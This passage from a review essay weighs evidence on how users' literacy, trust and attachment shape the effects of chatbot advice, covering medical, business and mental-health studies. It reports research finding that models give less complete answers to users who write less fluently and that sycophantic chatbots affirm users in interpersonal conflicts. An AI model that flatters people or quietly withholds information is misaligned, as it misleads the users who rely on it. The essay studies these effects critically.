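Human ratings may contribute to these differences, because most chatbots go through a later stage of training in which people rate answers and the model learns to produce the kind they rate highly. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters who know little about a subject prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so the model learns to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. They also suggest that this training may discourage a model from answering someone it might misinform. The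 first explanation fits their questions about common misconceptions well, but it fits *MIRA* less well because the answers there were correct but incomplete, though raters might also have rewarded short answers to simple questions. None of these studies tested the role of ratings by comparing the same model before and after training on them.

Another possible explanation is general brittleness, meaning that almost any departure from tidy text can shift the answer. Gourabathina and colleagues interpret their results this way. They found that extra spaces, which are hard to see as a sign of ignorance, also changed the advice, as did all-lowercase text. Lowercase text led to more wrong suggestions to manage at home than typing errors did. Less skilled users would still suffer from this brittleness if they write less tidily, but a developer would need to make the model more stable in general,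 as well as training it not to underestimate people.

Some of the gap in *MIRA* may also come from how the questions were worded. Asking how a shot "helps protect the body" arguably requests less detail than asking for its "mechanism of immune protection", yet Xu and colleagues scored both answers against the same checklist. A chatbot that answered each question as worded would show a literacy gap even if it inferred nothing about the user.

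### Whether simpler answers suit the reader

Doctors also leave things out when they explain something to patients with low health literacy, usually for good reason. A shorter answer might inform readers like these better, since participants in the Oxford trial had so much trouble choosing among a chatbot's suggestions.

This defence works for one of the matched pairs from *MIRA* but not for another. In the first, GPT-5.4 answered a question about caffeine in pregnancy, and only the high-literacy answer explained that a fetus has little activity of an enzyme that clears caffeine. Most people can decide how much coffee to drink without knowing that, and the low-literacy answer was still broadly useful. In the second, the low-literacy answer replaced the cutoff of 55 for low-glycaemic foods with a vague phrase. The cutoff is the part of the answer that a shopper can use, and it is no harder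 to read than the phrase.

Across all the prompts, low-literacy wording worsened the score for next steps by 0.078 and the main score by 0.117. The losses therefore extended beyond background theory to practical guidance, though they were smaller there. Xu and colleagues did not measure what readers understood or decided after reading the answers. Finding out whether the worse answers lead to worse decisions would require a trial that gives both kinds of answer to readers with low health literacy and compares their decisions.

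The defence of simpler answers also assumes that models simplify for the people who need it. *Dr. Bias* (Kondrup and Imouza, 2025) gave a small Llama model patient profiles that differed in age, sex and ethnicity, and found that Indigenous and intersex patients got advice that was harder to read. Even the advice to men required more than 22 years of schooling by a standard readability formula, so simpler wording would have helped every group. A model that infers a user's skill from their writing style will also sometimes be wrong, for instance about an immigrant doctor whose English is poor. Users can ask for less detail if they want it, but they won't know to ask for a cutoff they have never heard of.

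### Correcting the answers on the model's side

Developers can try to fix this without training users. Xu and colleagues wrote a corrective prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, for the model to adapt its language to the user while keeping the medical facts, risks and next steps the same. The main score improved by about 8% for Claude, 6% for Qwen and 2% for Llama, and by 1% for GPT-5.4. DeepSeek's score fell slightly, in some cases because its answers added warning signs or general next steps but dropped mechanisms and thresholds.

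These gains are averages over all wordings, and Xu and colleagues do not report whether the gap between high and low literacy narrowed. Claude's gain is still large enough to matter for less literate users. Based on the table above, Claude averaged about 2.40 on low-literacy prompts and about 2.25 on high-literacy prompts. If the correction of 0.184 helped both equally, the low-literacy score would fall to about 2.21, slightly better than the uncorrected high-literacy score. Under the same assumption, Qwen's corrected low-literacy score would also be better than its uncorrected high-literacy score, but GPT-5.4 improved by far less than its literacy gap.

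Singh and colleagues measured how much less accurate models were when a case was described in a patient's voice rather than a clinician's. Telling models to ignore the patient's voice removed only 14% of this gap, and did so by making answers to the clinical voice worse. It worked better to have the model first rewrite the patient's account as a clinician would, then answer from the rewritten version without seeing the original. This cut the gap from 9.8 points to 4.7 and raised accuracy on the patients' accounts by 3.9 points. Jin and colleagues tried a similar rewriting step and their one-point gap fell to half a point, but a change that small could easily be chance.

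A smaller gap is not always an improvement. When Singh and colleagues had the models fill in a structured form instead of writing prose, the gap shrank about as much as it had with prose, but overall accuracy was 7.1 points lower. When rewriting in prose, the models sometimes invented plausible details that the patient had never mentioned. Of the patients' accounts that the models had originally got right, they got about a fifth wrong after rewriting. A chatbot that used this method could ask the user to check its summary, but that would again rely on the user to spot the mistake.

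## Trust, attachment and critical distance

How a chatbot's answer affects someone also depends on how much they believe it and whether they act on it. Nadia and Tom read the same reassurance about their quarrels, but only Tom stopped ringing his brother because of it. Researchers have studied whether people's trust in the chatbot, attachment to it and knowledge of AI explain such differences.

### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

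Fang and colleagues measured several of these characteristics in the four-week study that found lonely people mostly stayed lonely. They randomly assigned the 981 participants to nine conditions, which combined three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice and an expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation. Some participants could talk about anything, some got a new personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and some got a new impersonal topic each day, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required five, though one averaged nearly 28.

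One of the outcomes was emotional dependence, which covers feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at being separated from it. After the first week the average was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most people were hardly dependent. The table shows some of the links between participants' characteristics and their final scores, adjusted for earlier scores on the same outcome.

| Characteristic | Measured | Outcome after four weeks | Coefficient |
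|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to become attached to others | Start | Loneliness | +0.11 |
| Earlier use of companion chatbots | Start | Emotional dependence | +0.12 |
| Trust in the chatbot | End | Emotional dependence | +0.13 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend | End | Emotional dependence | +0.04 |
| Empathy towards the chatbot | End | Loneliness | −0.06 |

A coefficient of 0.13 means people who scored one point higher on trust finished about 0.13 of a point higher on dependence than others with the same earlier score. That is less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Companion chatbots are products that people use mainly for company, such as Replika and Character.ai.

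Fang and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and mainly describe the statistically significant links. They mention ten characteristics and perceptions and four outcomes, which makes at least 40 possible coefficients, and about two of those would look significant by chance alone. A strict correction for 40 tests would lower the significance threshold to 0.00125 (0.05 ÷ 40). The first three rows of the table would still be significant, with p-values at or below 0.001, but the last two would not.

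Like loneliness at the start, all five characteristics predict outcomes but may or may not moderate the effect of using a chatbot, since everyone in the study used one. The researchers also measured trust only at the end. Trust may lead to dependence, but people may also come to trust a chatbot because they depend on it.

Fang and colleagues write that the negative effects of chatbots are "more pronounced" for people who had used companion chatbots before, but concede that they cannot establish causation. Their data support only the narrower claim that these people ended the month more dependent. People who talked for longer each day also finished lonelier and more dependent, but they chose how long to talk, and a bad month could have caused both the longer conversations and the worse outcomes.

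### Acting on personal advice

Trust matters most when people act on what they are told. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK, talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Participants were randomly assigned to nine conditions. In eight, they discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the researchers varied whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, called for concrete actions, and included personal details about the participant. In the ninth, the control, participants discussed a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later and reported what they had done.

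Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the control condition, where the chatbot also made suggestions. Giving the chatbot personal details raised the first figure from 73.6% to 77.7%.

Following the advice brought no lasting benefit over talking about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, but by the follow-up the difference had almost vanished (−0.02 on a combined wellbeing score, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04). People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to change something may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The control group also talked to a chatbot, so we can't tell from this result how either conversation compares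 with having none.

Luettgau and colleagues found that religious believers, younger people and more experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the chatbot's advice, though the interval for experience only just excludes zero. Education made no detectable difference. A combined measure of how much people wrote, questioned and objected during the conversation didn't predict whether they followed the advice, so arguing with a chatbot may be a poor sign of critical distance.

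People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones. Even among those who rated their problem very severe, 62% followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues find this worrying because people did not seem to become more careful when more was at stake. But a safety filter had removed potentially harmful replies, which were only 0.09% of the total, and most of the remaining advice was probably sensible. Following sensible advice about a serious problem is reasonable. To detect poor judgement, researchers would have to test whether people also follow bad advice, which would be hard to do ethically with real problems.

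### Emotional closeness

Some research suggests that attachment to a chatbot can also benefit users, so keeping a distance may not always be the best advice. *Mental health apps work best when you feel emotionally close* (Welstead, 2025) describes a study in which University of Sussex researchers analysed feedback from 4,000 users of Wysa, an app designed for mental health support. Users who felt close to the app described gains in confidence and energy, and many called it a friend, a companion or a therapist.

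The proposed explanation is a loop in which a user discloses something personal and feels safe, grateful and free from judgement. That feeling helps them think differently about their life and makes further disclosure easier, so the relationship deepens. This is plausible, and it connects with the Oxford trial, where people often left out facts the chatbot needed. Someone who feels safe may tell it more and get better advice.

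But user feedback is weak evidence that closeness caused the improvement. People who are getting better may grow fond of whatever they are using, and people who quit the app may never have sent feedback. The university's first announcement, *AI therapy works best when you feel emotionally close to your chatbot*, said that therapy was "more successful" when users developed this intimacy. The version published eight days later refers instead to positive changes in wellbeing, which is closer to what feedback can support.

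Other research suggests that the bond is real and not limited to a few vulnerable people. In the diary study *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, 7 of 12 participants with low wellbeing formed at least a light emotional bond with a chatbot, as did 11 of 14 with higher wellbeing. The review *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?* cites one study in which users rated their bond with a digital tool about as highly as patients rate their bond with a therapist. These ratings measure how close people feel, and people can feel close to a chatbot that gives poor advice.

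So the closeness that leads Tom to open up may also stop him asking whether the chatbot is right. Human therapists face a similar problem, but they use the bond partly to tell patients things they do not want to hear. Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, argues that chatbots tend to affirm people instead. Runyu Shi, one of the Sussex researchers, warns that users can get "stuck in a self-fulfilling loop" where nothing challenges their dangerous perceptions. On this view, the danger of closeness depends heavily on whether the chatbot ever disagrees.

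The Sussex results are also compatible with those of Fang and colleagues. The Sussex study looked at an app built for mental health, Fang and colleagues looked mainly at ChatGPT, and they measured different things. A person can feel more confident after a month of using a chatbot and also find it harder to do without.

### Flattering answers

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation close to Tom's. In one experiment, 800 people in the US talked with GPT-4o for eight exchanges about a real conflict from their own past. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified.

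People who talked to the flattering version of the chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who talked to a disapproving version, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. The differences might have been smaller if the comparison had been with a neutral chatbot.

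In another experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply, which was either warm and personal or machine-like. The tone did not significantly change how much flattery affected their judgement. A friendly manner in a single message is apparently not enough to make people less critical. The experiment could not test the effect of closeness that builds over months of conversation.

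Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the effects depended on people's demographics, personality and familiarity with AI. Flattery remained the dominant influence after they allowed for these traits. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) concluded that anyone can be susceptible, not just vulnerable or technologically naive users.

That conclusion is sound as a warning, but the experiments could easily have missed a moderate difference between groups. In the live conversations, the effect on willingness to make amends was −0.49 (95% interval −0.75 to −0.22). Comparing the effects in the more and less AI-literate halves of the sample would roughly double the margin of error, to about ±0.53. If flattery reduced willingness by 0.75 in one half and 0.25 in the other, a study of this size would miss the difference about half the time. The test of knowledge was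 also crude, since it counted how many AI models a person had heard of.

In an experiment with 801 people, flattery had a stronger effect on those who saw the adviser as objective. The additional effects were about half the size of the average effects (for making amends, an additional −0.52 compared with an average of −1.04). Positive attitudes towards AI also amplified the influence of flattery. Seeing a chatbot as objective is nearly the opposite of critical distance, so the first finding is the most direct evidence here that critical distance might protect people. However, participants could judge the adviser's objectivity only after reading its reply, and those who had just been told they were right had a reason to find it fair. In the live conversations, people described the flattering chatbot as "objective" and "free from bias".

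### Measuring AI literacy and critical distance

Researchers measure AI literacy in several ways, which do not all measure the same thing. One is to count the AI models that someone has heard of. Many researchers use self-ratings, such as SNAIL, a 31-item questionnaire on technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, object that self-ratings often measure how much people believe they know. They used multiple-choice tests of 25 and 17 questions with right and wrong answers.

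Researchers often use experience as a substitute for both, which may be misleading. When Tully and colleagues tested 401 people, those who scored lower reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months. If that is generally true, the experienced users who followed more advice in the UK study may have known less about AI than the others. A researcher who treated experience as a sign of literacy would then conclude that literacy makes people more compliant.

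Critical distance is harder to measure because it is a habit, and a person can know what training data is and still believe everything a chatbot says. Among the self-ratings, SNAIL's questions on critical appraisal come closest to measuring it. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) compared these ratings with behaviour. In the study, 246 people solved 20 logic problems from a US law school admission test with ChatGPT's help and said how confident they were in each answer.

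The researchers then calculated how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the average participant reached only 0.62. The score had almost no correlation with self-rated critical appraisal (0.03). People who described themselves as critical users were more confident overall, but no better at sensing which of their answers were wrong.

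A better test of critical distance would include both good and bad advice. The score would be the percentage of good advice a person follows minus the percentage of bad advice they follow. Someone who follows 80% of the good advice and 70% of the bad would score 10, while someone who follows 60% of the good and 20% of the bad would score 40. Anyone who accepts all the advice or rejects all of it would score zero, which seems right because they aren't checking it.

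### Whether literacy protects

Tully and colleagues found in seven studies that people with lower AI literacy were generally more receptive to AI. In one, 234 students took the 25-question test and then said how far they would rely on a chatbot for written assignments. Those who scored lower were willing to hand over more of the work. A belief that AI was better does not explain this, because in a separate study of 1,000 people, those with lower literacy rated AI as less capable. They also feared it more, but were more likely to find it magical and feel awe at it.

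In an experiment with 1,006 people, lower literacy was associated with a stronger preference for AI over a human when the task seemed to need distinctly human qualities, such as emotion or a sense of humour. For other tasks, the link reversed. Emotional support surely needs these qualities, so people with lower literacy may be especially drawn to using chatbots for it, which is the use that worries clinicians most.

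Tully and colleagues' results bear on who is drawn to chatbots, but the researchers did not measure whether those users are harmed. They also suggest that companies may profit from aiming AI products at customers with lower AI literacy and presenting AI as magical, which might make the people least able to judge a chatbot some of its keenest users. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) acknowledges that selling AI as magic may lead people to overestimate it.

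Fernandes and colleagues report evidence that seems to suggest the opposite, that literacy leads to overconfidence. Their participants solved about 13 of the 20 problems on average but believed they had solved 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, and an earlier sample without AI averaged 9.45. People who rated their technical understanding more highly overestimated themselves more, but the correlation was 0.21, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation. The correlations for critical appraisal and practical use were smaller and not statistically significant.

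The paper's summary links higher AI literacy to less accurate self-assessment, but the literacy scores were themselves self-assessments. People who overrate their logic may also overrate their understanding of AI, and the correlation would then reflect a general habit of thinking well of oneself. The researchers also gave the questionnaire after the logic problems, so people who felt they had done very well with ChatGPT might have rated their AI skills more highly. An objective test of AI literacy beforehand would have avoided both flaws.

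Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, takes the finding more at face value in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. He suggests that AI literacy "might be very technical" and may do little to help people interact well with AI. Ms. A's case fits that suggestion, but confirming it would require comparing people's technical knowledge with the checking they actually do.

### Warnings, labels and training

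None of these studies taught people about AI and then measured whether they relied on chatbots less or came to less harm, though they do include some milder interventions.

Luettgau and colleagues told all participants that the advice came from a language model and that they should treat it with caution. Three-quarters of those who discussed a problem followed the advice anyway. There was no unwarned group to compare them with, so the warning may still have deterred some people.

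In the experiment with 801 people, Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned participants to be told that the same replies came from a person or from an AI. Flattery swayed both groups to a similar degree. However, a label can affect how close people feel. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* reports that people felt closer to an AI than to a human partner after an intimate exchange, but only when the researchers had labelled the AI as human. Reminding users that they are talking to a machine might therefore weaken the bond without making them less open to flattery, which would leave them worse off if the bond is what helps.

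In a second study, Fernandes and colleagues offered 452 people money for judging their own performance accurately. Those who used AI still overestimated how well they had done.

Cheng and colleagues propose training modelled on "inoculation" against misinformation, which shows people examples of a misleading technique so that they recognise it later. For chatbots, this might mean showing Tom how the answer changes when he tells the story of the quarrel from his brother's side. This is more specific than a lesson on how language models work, and it aims to teach the habit he lacks.

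A trial of such training would need to assign people to it at random and test their knowledge beforehand. It should then record how often they follow good and bad advice, how much they disclose, and how they are doing some weeks later. Measuring trust alone would not be enough, because training that made Tom suspicious of everything would lower his trust but also lead him to reject good advice.

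## Which users gain and which lose in randomised trials

A randomised trial can show whether user skill changes a chatbot's effect if the researchers compare the effect on skilled and less skilled users. Few chatbot trials report this comparison. A reported finding of no difference is evidence that skill doesn't change the effect, and a more precise estimate makes that evidence stronger. We learn nothing about the role of skill from trials that don't report the comparison.

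### Business advice in Kenya

The clearest case of one chatbot helping some people and harming others comes from small businesses. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs recruited through Facebook in 2023. They ran businesses such as poultry farms, clothes shops and fast-food stalls, and the typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. The researchers randomly gave about half of them a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp that answered each question with three to five suggestions. The others got links to business training guides, which almost nobody used, so this group shows roughly what happens without help. The researchers then asked everyone about revenue and profit four times over two months.

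The final version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in *Management Science*, reports that an AI adviser had no detectable effect on average. In a comparison planned in advance, the adviser made owners whose businesses started below the median do nearly 10% worse, while those who started above it may have done over 15% better. The 2024 version reported a similar pattern, with a loss of 8% and a gain of 15%.

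The online appendix shows how firm each result is. Otis and colleagues give the p-values below, with a correction for having run several tests.

| | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Effect on weaker performers | under 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Effect on stronger performers | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Difference between the two | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The loss among weaker performers is better established than the gain among stronger ones.

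Past revenue and profit are only rough measures of skill, because a shop can do well thanks to its location or its owner's savings. The survey also measured ChatGPT use, which is closer to AI literacy. Before the trial, 36% of the owners used ChatGPT at least once a week. The adviser's effect did not differ detectably between them and the other owners (p = 0.52), though profits vary so much that the trial could have missed a moderate difference.

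### What the entrepreneurs did with the advice

Otis and colleagues looked for an explanation in the WhatsApp messages. Weaker and stronger performers asked questions of similar length about similar topics, and got answers of similar length. Weaker performers sent slightly more messages, an average of 18.7 compared with 15.5. The median owner in each group received 15 suggestions.

Weaker and stronger performers acted on different suggestions. Among weaker performers in the control group, 41% mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business, and access to the adviser raised this share by 12 percentage points. Access did not raise the share among stronger performers, who described more unusual changes, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or stocking a new car wash detergent.

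Discounts and advertising cannot fully explain the loss, because about 55% of stronger performers in the control group mentioned them, compared with 53% of weaker performers who had the adviser. The same price cut may help one stall clear old stock and ruin another, but the researchers could not measure whether each change suited the business that made it. In a February 2024 version, Otis and colleagues attributed the loss to weaker performers asking for help with harder tasks, but later versions report no such difference in the questions. The loss stayed much the same while the explanation changed, so the loss is more certain than any explanation of it.

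Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, conclude that weaker-performing owners followed generic or misleading advice because they lacked the judgement to filter it out. This is plausible, but nobody tested the owners' judgement directly.

Two conversations in the appendix illustrate how users can filter advice. The owner of a fast-food stall, one of the stronger performers, asked how to beat the competition, then objected to three of the five ideas because new dishes would raise prices for low-income customers, community events would cost money, and the owner knew little about loyalty programmes. These objections gave the adviser facts about the business that it did not have, and it replied with cheaper versions, such as paper punch cards. A milk seller from the weaker half more often typed the number of a suggestion to hear more about it. The seller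 tried adding yoghurt, which didn't work, and then asked what else to sell. Two examples are not enough to show that such habits caused the results.

The researchers had told everyone with the adviser that its advice might be incorrect or unhelpful, and encouraged them to think carefully about what to implement. As in the UK study of personal advice, a general warning did not prevent the problem.

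### Why novices gained in customer service

Among customer-service workers, by contrast, the less skilled gained most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better, while the most skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality. The study was not a randomised trial, so the comparison assumes that performance was following similar trends among agents who got the assistant early and those who got it later, before either group had it.

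Whether less skilled or more skilled users gain more may depend partly on who chooses the question. In customer service, the customer chooses it, so a novice agent does not have to work out which problem is worth raising. A Kenyan shop owner has to decide whether to ask about prices, stock or staff, and may never think of the most useful question.

Which users gain may also depend on who judges the chatbot's answer and how soon. A support agent sees within minutes whether a suggestion has solved the customer's problem. A shop owner has to judge the advice alone and finds out whether it worked weeks later, from sales that also depend on competitors and the time of year.

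The tools also differed. The company's assistant was trained on past support conversations and could suggest what the company's best agents tended to say, so a novice who copied it was in effect copying a good colleague. The Kenyan adviser was ordinary GPT-4 with written instructions and had no comparable record of what successful milk sellers do.

Otis and colleagues make a similar argument about the range of advice. Judgement matters most when a chatbot offers a mixture of helpful and harmful suggestions, and less when nearly all of them are good. Suppose half the suggestions would raise profits by 10% and half would lower them by 10%. An owner who picks a good one 80% of the time can expect

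0.8 × 10% − 0.2 × 10% = +6%.

An owner who picks suggestions at random can expect no change in profits. If every suggestion would raise profits by at least 5%, even the owner who chose worst would gain at least 5%.

Being unable to tell good advice from bad does not by itself explain the weaker performers' loss of nearly 10%, because if good and bad advice were evenly balanced, following it indiscriminately would lead to no change. The weaker performers must have been drawn to the worse suggestions, perhaps because a discount is easy to try, or most of the suggestions must have been bad for businesses like theirs. Acting on the advice may also have taken time and money they would otherwise have spent better.

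Asking ChatGPT for emotional support looks more like the Kenyan case. Tom chooses what to ask and judges the answer himself, and he may not learn for months how much it harmed him to stop ringing his brother. An app built around therapists' exercises is closer to the customer-service assistant, because it supplies expert practice whether or not the user knows to ask for it. User skill should therefore matter less with such an app, and a large trial in Mexico partly tests this.

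### An app for women in Mexico

*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a randomised trial of Mindsurf, an app based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question harmful thoughts and change what they do. The app combines an AI chatbot with guided exercises, a mood diary and self-assessments. The chatbot covers only mental health topics and directs users to suitable exercises. In 2025 the researchers recruited 1,964 women with at least mild distress and randomly gave half of them free access, while the other half had to wait six months.

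The app improved mental health by an average of 0.29 standard deviations across surveys at one, two and six months. At six months the effect was 0.25, although fewer than one woman in ten was still using the app in a given week. Women with access used it for about four hours in total. They were also 5 percentage points more likely than the control group (15%) to have seen a therapist in the previous month, but this accounted for very little of the improvement.

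The trial found no evidence of harm on average. Across the surveys, 7.5% of women with the app had severe depression, compared with 10.0% of those without it. The app could have pushed a few women into severe depression even if it lowered the overall rate.

All these outcomes are self-reports from women who knew whether they had the app. To check whether the women were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, Angelucci and colleagues told a random fifth of respondents that the research team expected the app to improve wellbeing, then repeated some questions. The answers did not shift in the app's favour. But the test was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable shift, since its 95% interval includes a favourable shift of 0.50 points on a questionnaire where the app's effect was 0.55.

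The trial says more about some parts of user skill than others:

| Characteristic at the start | Effect on mental health (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| No therapy in the previous year | 0.29 |
| Therapy in the previous year | 0.28 |
| Mild distress | 0.21 |
| Moderate distress | 0.42 |
| Severe distress | 0.28 |
| Education | Recorded, but no separate effects reported |
| AI literacy, health literacy | No measure reported |

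The evidence indicates that earlier therapy made little or no difference to how much women benefited from this app. The estimated gap between women with and without recent therapy is −0.009, with a 95% interval from about −0.11 to 0.10. Any advantage from recent therapy was probably no more than about a third of the average effect. People apparently do not need recent therapy to benefit from a chatbot that comes with structured exercises.

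However, the measure of therapy is crude. It covers about a year, and a single visit may count as much as months of treatment. Some women in the "no therapy" row may have had years of it earlier in life, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. The result is also hard to apply to ChatGPT, which does not steer a conversation about a quarrel towards a breathing exercise or a sleep routine.

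About 63% of the women had some tertiary education, but the researchers do not report whether the app worked better for women with more or less of it. Their statistical models could adjust for schooling, which removes differences in outcome that go with education but doesn't test whether education changes the app's effect.

Angelucci and colleagues also used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates the average effect among women with similar starting characteristics. The estimates ranged from zero to about 0.5 standard deviations, so they found no group identifiable from the recorded characteristics that the app harmed on average. This does not rule out losses among women who treat a chatbot's reassurance as conclusive, because nobody measured that habit and such women could be scattered among groups that gain overall.

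### Severity and regression to the mean

The Mexican trial also suggests that women in worse mental health at the start gained more. On a broad index of distress, wellbeing and stress, the effect was about 0.07 larger across the surveys, and 0.11 larger at six months, for women who started one standard deviation worse.

A result like this is suspect because people with very bad scores tend to improve even without treatment. A score reflects someone's usual state and also temporary events, such as a bad night or a row at work. If researchers pick people with bad scores, many of them will have been having an unusually bad day, and most of those will score better next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the correlation between two measurements is 0.6, people who start two standard deviations worse than average will be about 1.2 worse at the second measurement, an improvement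 of 0.8. People who start one standard deviation worse will improve by only 0.4. Severity then appears to predict a better response, even though nobody has been treated.

The control group in Mexico shows how much people can improve without the app. On a wellbeing scale from 0 to 100, the women without access who answered the six-month survey went from about 31 to 38. Those with access ended 4.6 points higher still. A study that followed only app users would have seen a rise of nearly 12 points, of which the app had caused about two-fifths. (The rest need not all be regression to the mean, as some women in the control group were seeing therapists and others may simply have recovered.)

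Regression to the mean cannot explain the 0.07, though, because it affects women with and without the app alike. It cancels out when researchers compare the two groups at the same starting severity, and the 0.07 is the difference between such comparisons.

When Angelucci and colleagues grouped the women by their scores on a short screening questionnaire, those with moderate distress gained the most. The effect on severely distressed women was significantly smaller, and not distinguishable from the effect on mildly distressed women. A single figure such as 0.07 describes a straight-line relationship, so it cannot show a peak in the middle. The most distressed group still gained on average, which matters because severe distress is one of the vulnerabilities that worry clinicians most.

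Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Generative AI Is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression and Anxiety*, followed 305 adults who used a chatbot built for mental health. They used growth mixture models to sort people into classes by how their symptoms changed over time. The study had no control group, so whether people were in a class that improved does not show whether the chatbot helped them.

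But Tom would be classed as an improver, even though he would have improved more without the chatbot. Another user might stay at 40 all month and be classed as not improving, even though she would have dropped to 30 without the chatbot. So if less educated users were more common in a class that did not improve, education would be a predictor of improvement but not necessarily a moderator of the chatbot's effect.

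### What the meta-analyses compared

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials, found that mental health chatbots help users on average. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, combined 29 trials in adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.55 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.26 at the end of treatment, but the researchers rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, combined 14 trials of chatbots that generate their own replies. They found an average benefit of 0.30, with a 95% interval that only just excludes zero (0.004 to 0.59).

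Neither team lists user skill among the moderators it describes. Gong and colleagues examined symptom profile, type of control group, length of treatment, platform, type of chatbot, country, risk of bias and the proportion of women. Zhang and colleagues recorded average age, sex, country, whether participants came from clinical settings, and features of the chatbot and the treatment. These choices are reasonable, since a meta-analysis can use only what the original trials report. But neither meta-analysis examined whether results differ by AI literacy, health literacy, earlier therapy or critical distance.

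Even if every trial had reported its participants' average skill, comparing those averages would not have shown which users gain and which lose, as the hypothetical trials below illustrate.

| | Share of skilled users | Effect on skilled users | Effect on less skilled users | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of a weaker chatbot | 80% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Trial of a better chatbot | 20% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.44 |

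In both trials, skilled users gain 0.2 more than the others. Yet the trial with more skilled users has the smaller average effect, because it tested a worse chatbot. Someone who saw only the first and last columns of numbers would conclude that skill reduces the benefit. Statisticians call this mistake the ecological fallacy. Random assignment doesn't prevent it, because it makes the groups within a trial comparable but not the trials themselves.

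Gong and colleagues did find that the effect on anxiety varied with the proportion of women in the trial. Trials that recruited more women may also have used different chatbots or control groups, so this finding does not show that chatbots affect women's anxiety differently from men's.

Zhang and colleagues give a prediction interval of −0.85 to 1.67, the range in which the true average effect in a new trial would be expected to fall. The interval includes considerable harm, but it describes the averages of whole trials rather than the effects on individual users, so the share of it below zero is not the share of users harmed. Differences between the chatbots could explain all of the variation between trials.

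### Deterioration in internet therapy

Researchers can avoid the ecological fallacy by collecting each participant's data from the original trials and comparing people within each trial. They have done this for internet therapy, in which people work through CBT lessons online. Like chatbots, these programmes require users to read, understand and apply advice largely by themselves.

Ebert, Donkin and colleagues (2016), in *Does Internet-based guided-self-help for depression cause harm?*, pooled data on 2,079 people from 18 trials. They counted people as worse if their depression score worsened by more than measurement error would explain. By this measure, 3.4% of people who received the treatment got worse, compared with 7.6% of those who did not, so on average the treatment reduced the risk of getting worse.

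Lower education was associated with more deterioration. Among less educated participants, the deterioration rate with treatment did not differ significantly from the rate without it. The protection seen in the whole sample therefore could not be established for this group, but this does not show that treatment harmed them. The whole treated sample contained only a few dozen cases of deterioration, and a subgroup would have contained fewer. About nine less educated participants improved for each one who deteriorated, though some would have improved without treatment.

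A second pooled analysis, *For Better or Worse* (Rozental, Magnusson and colleagues, 2017), found a similar pattern in data from 2,866 people in 29 trials of internet CBT for a wider range of problems. Among those who received treatment, people with a university degree had about half the odds of deteriorating (odds ratio 0.54). There was no significant link in the control groups. We would expect this if education helps people use the treatment, but finding a significant link in only one group is weak evidence that the link differs between them. The control groups were smaller, so chance could more easily have hidden a link there.

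Rozental and colleagues also found that people with more severe symptoms at the start were less likely to deteriorate. Regression to the mean alone would produce this result, and someone near the top of a symptom scale has little room to get worse.

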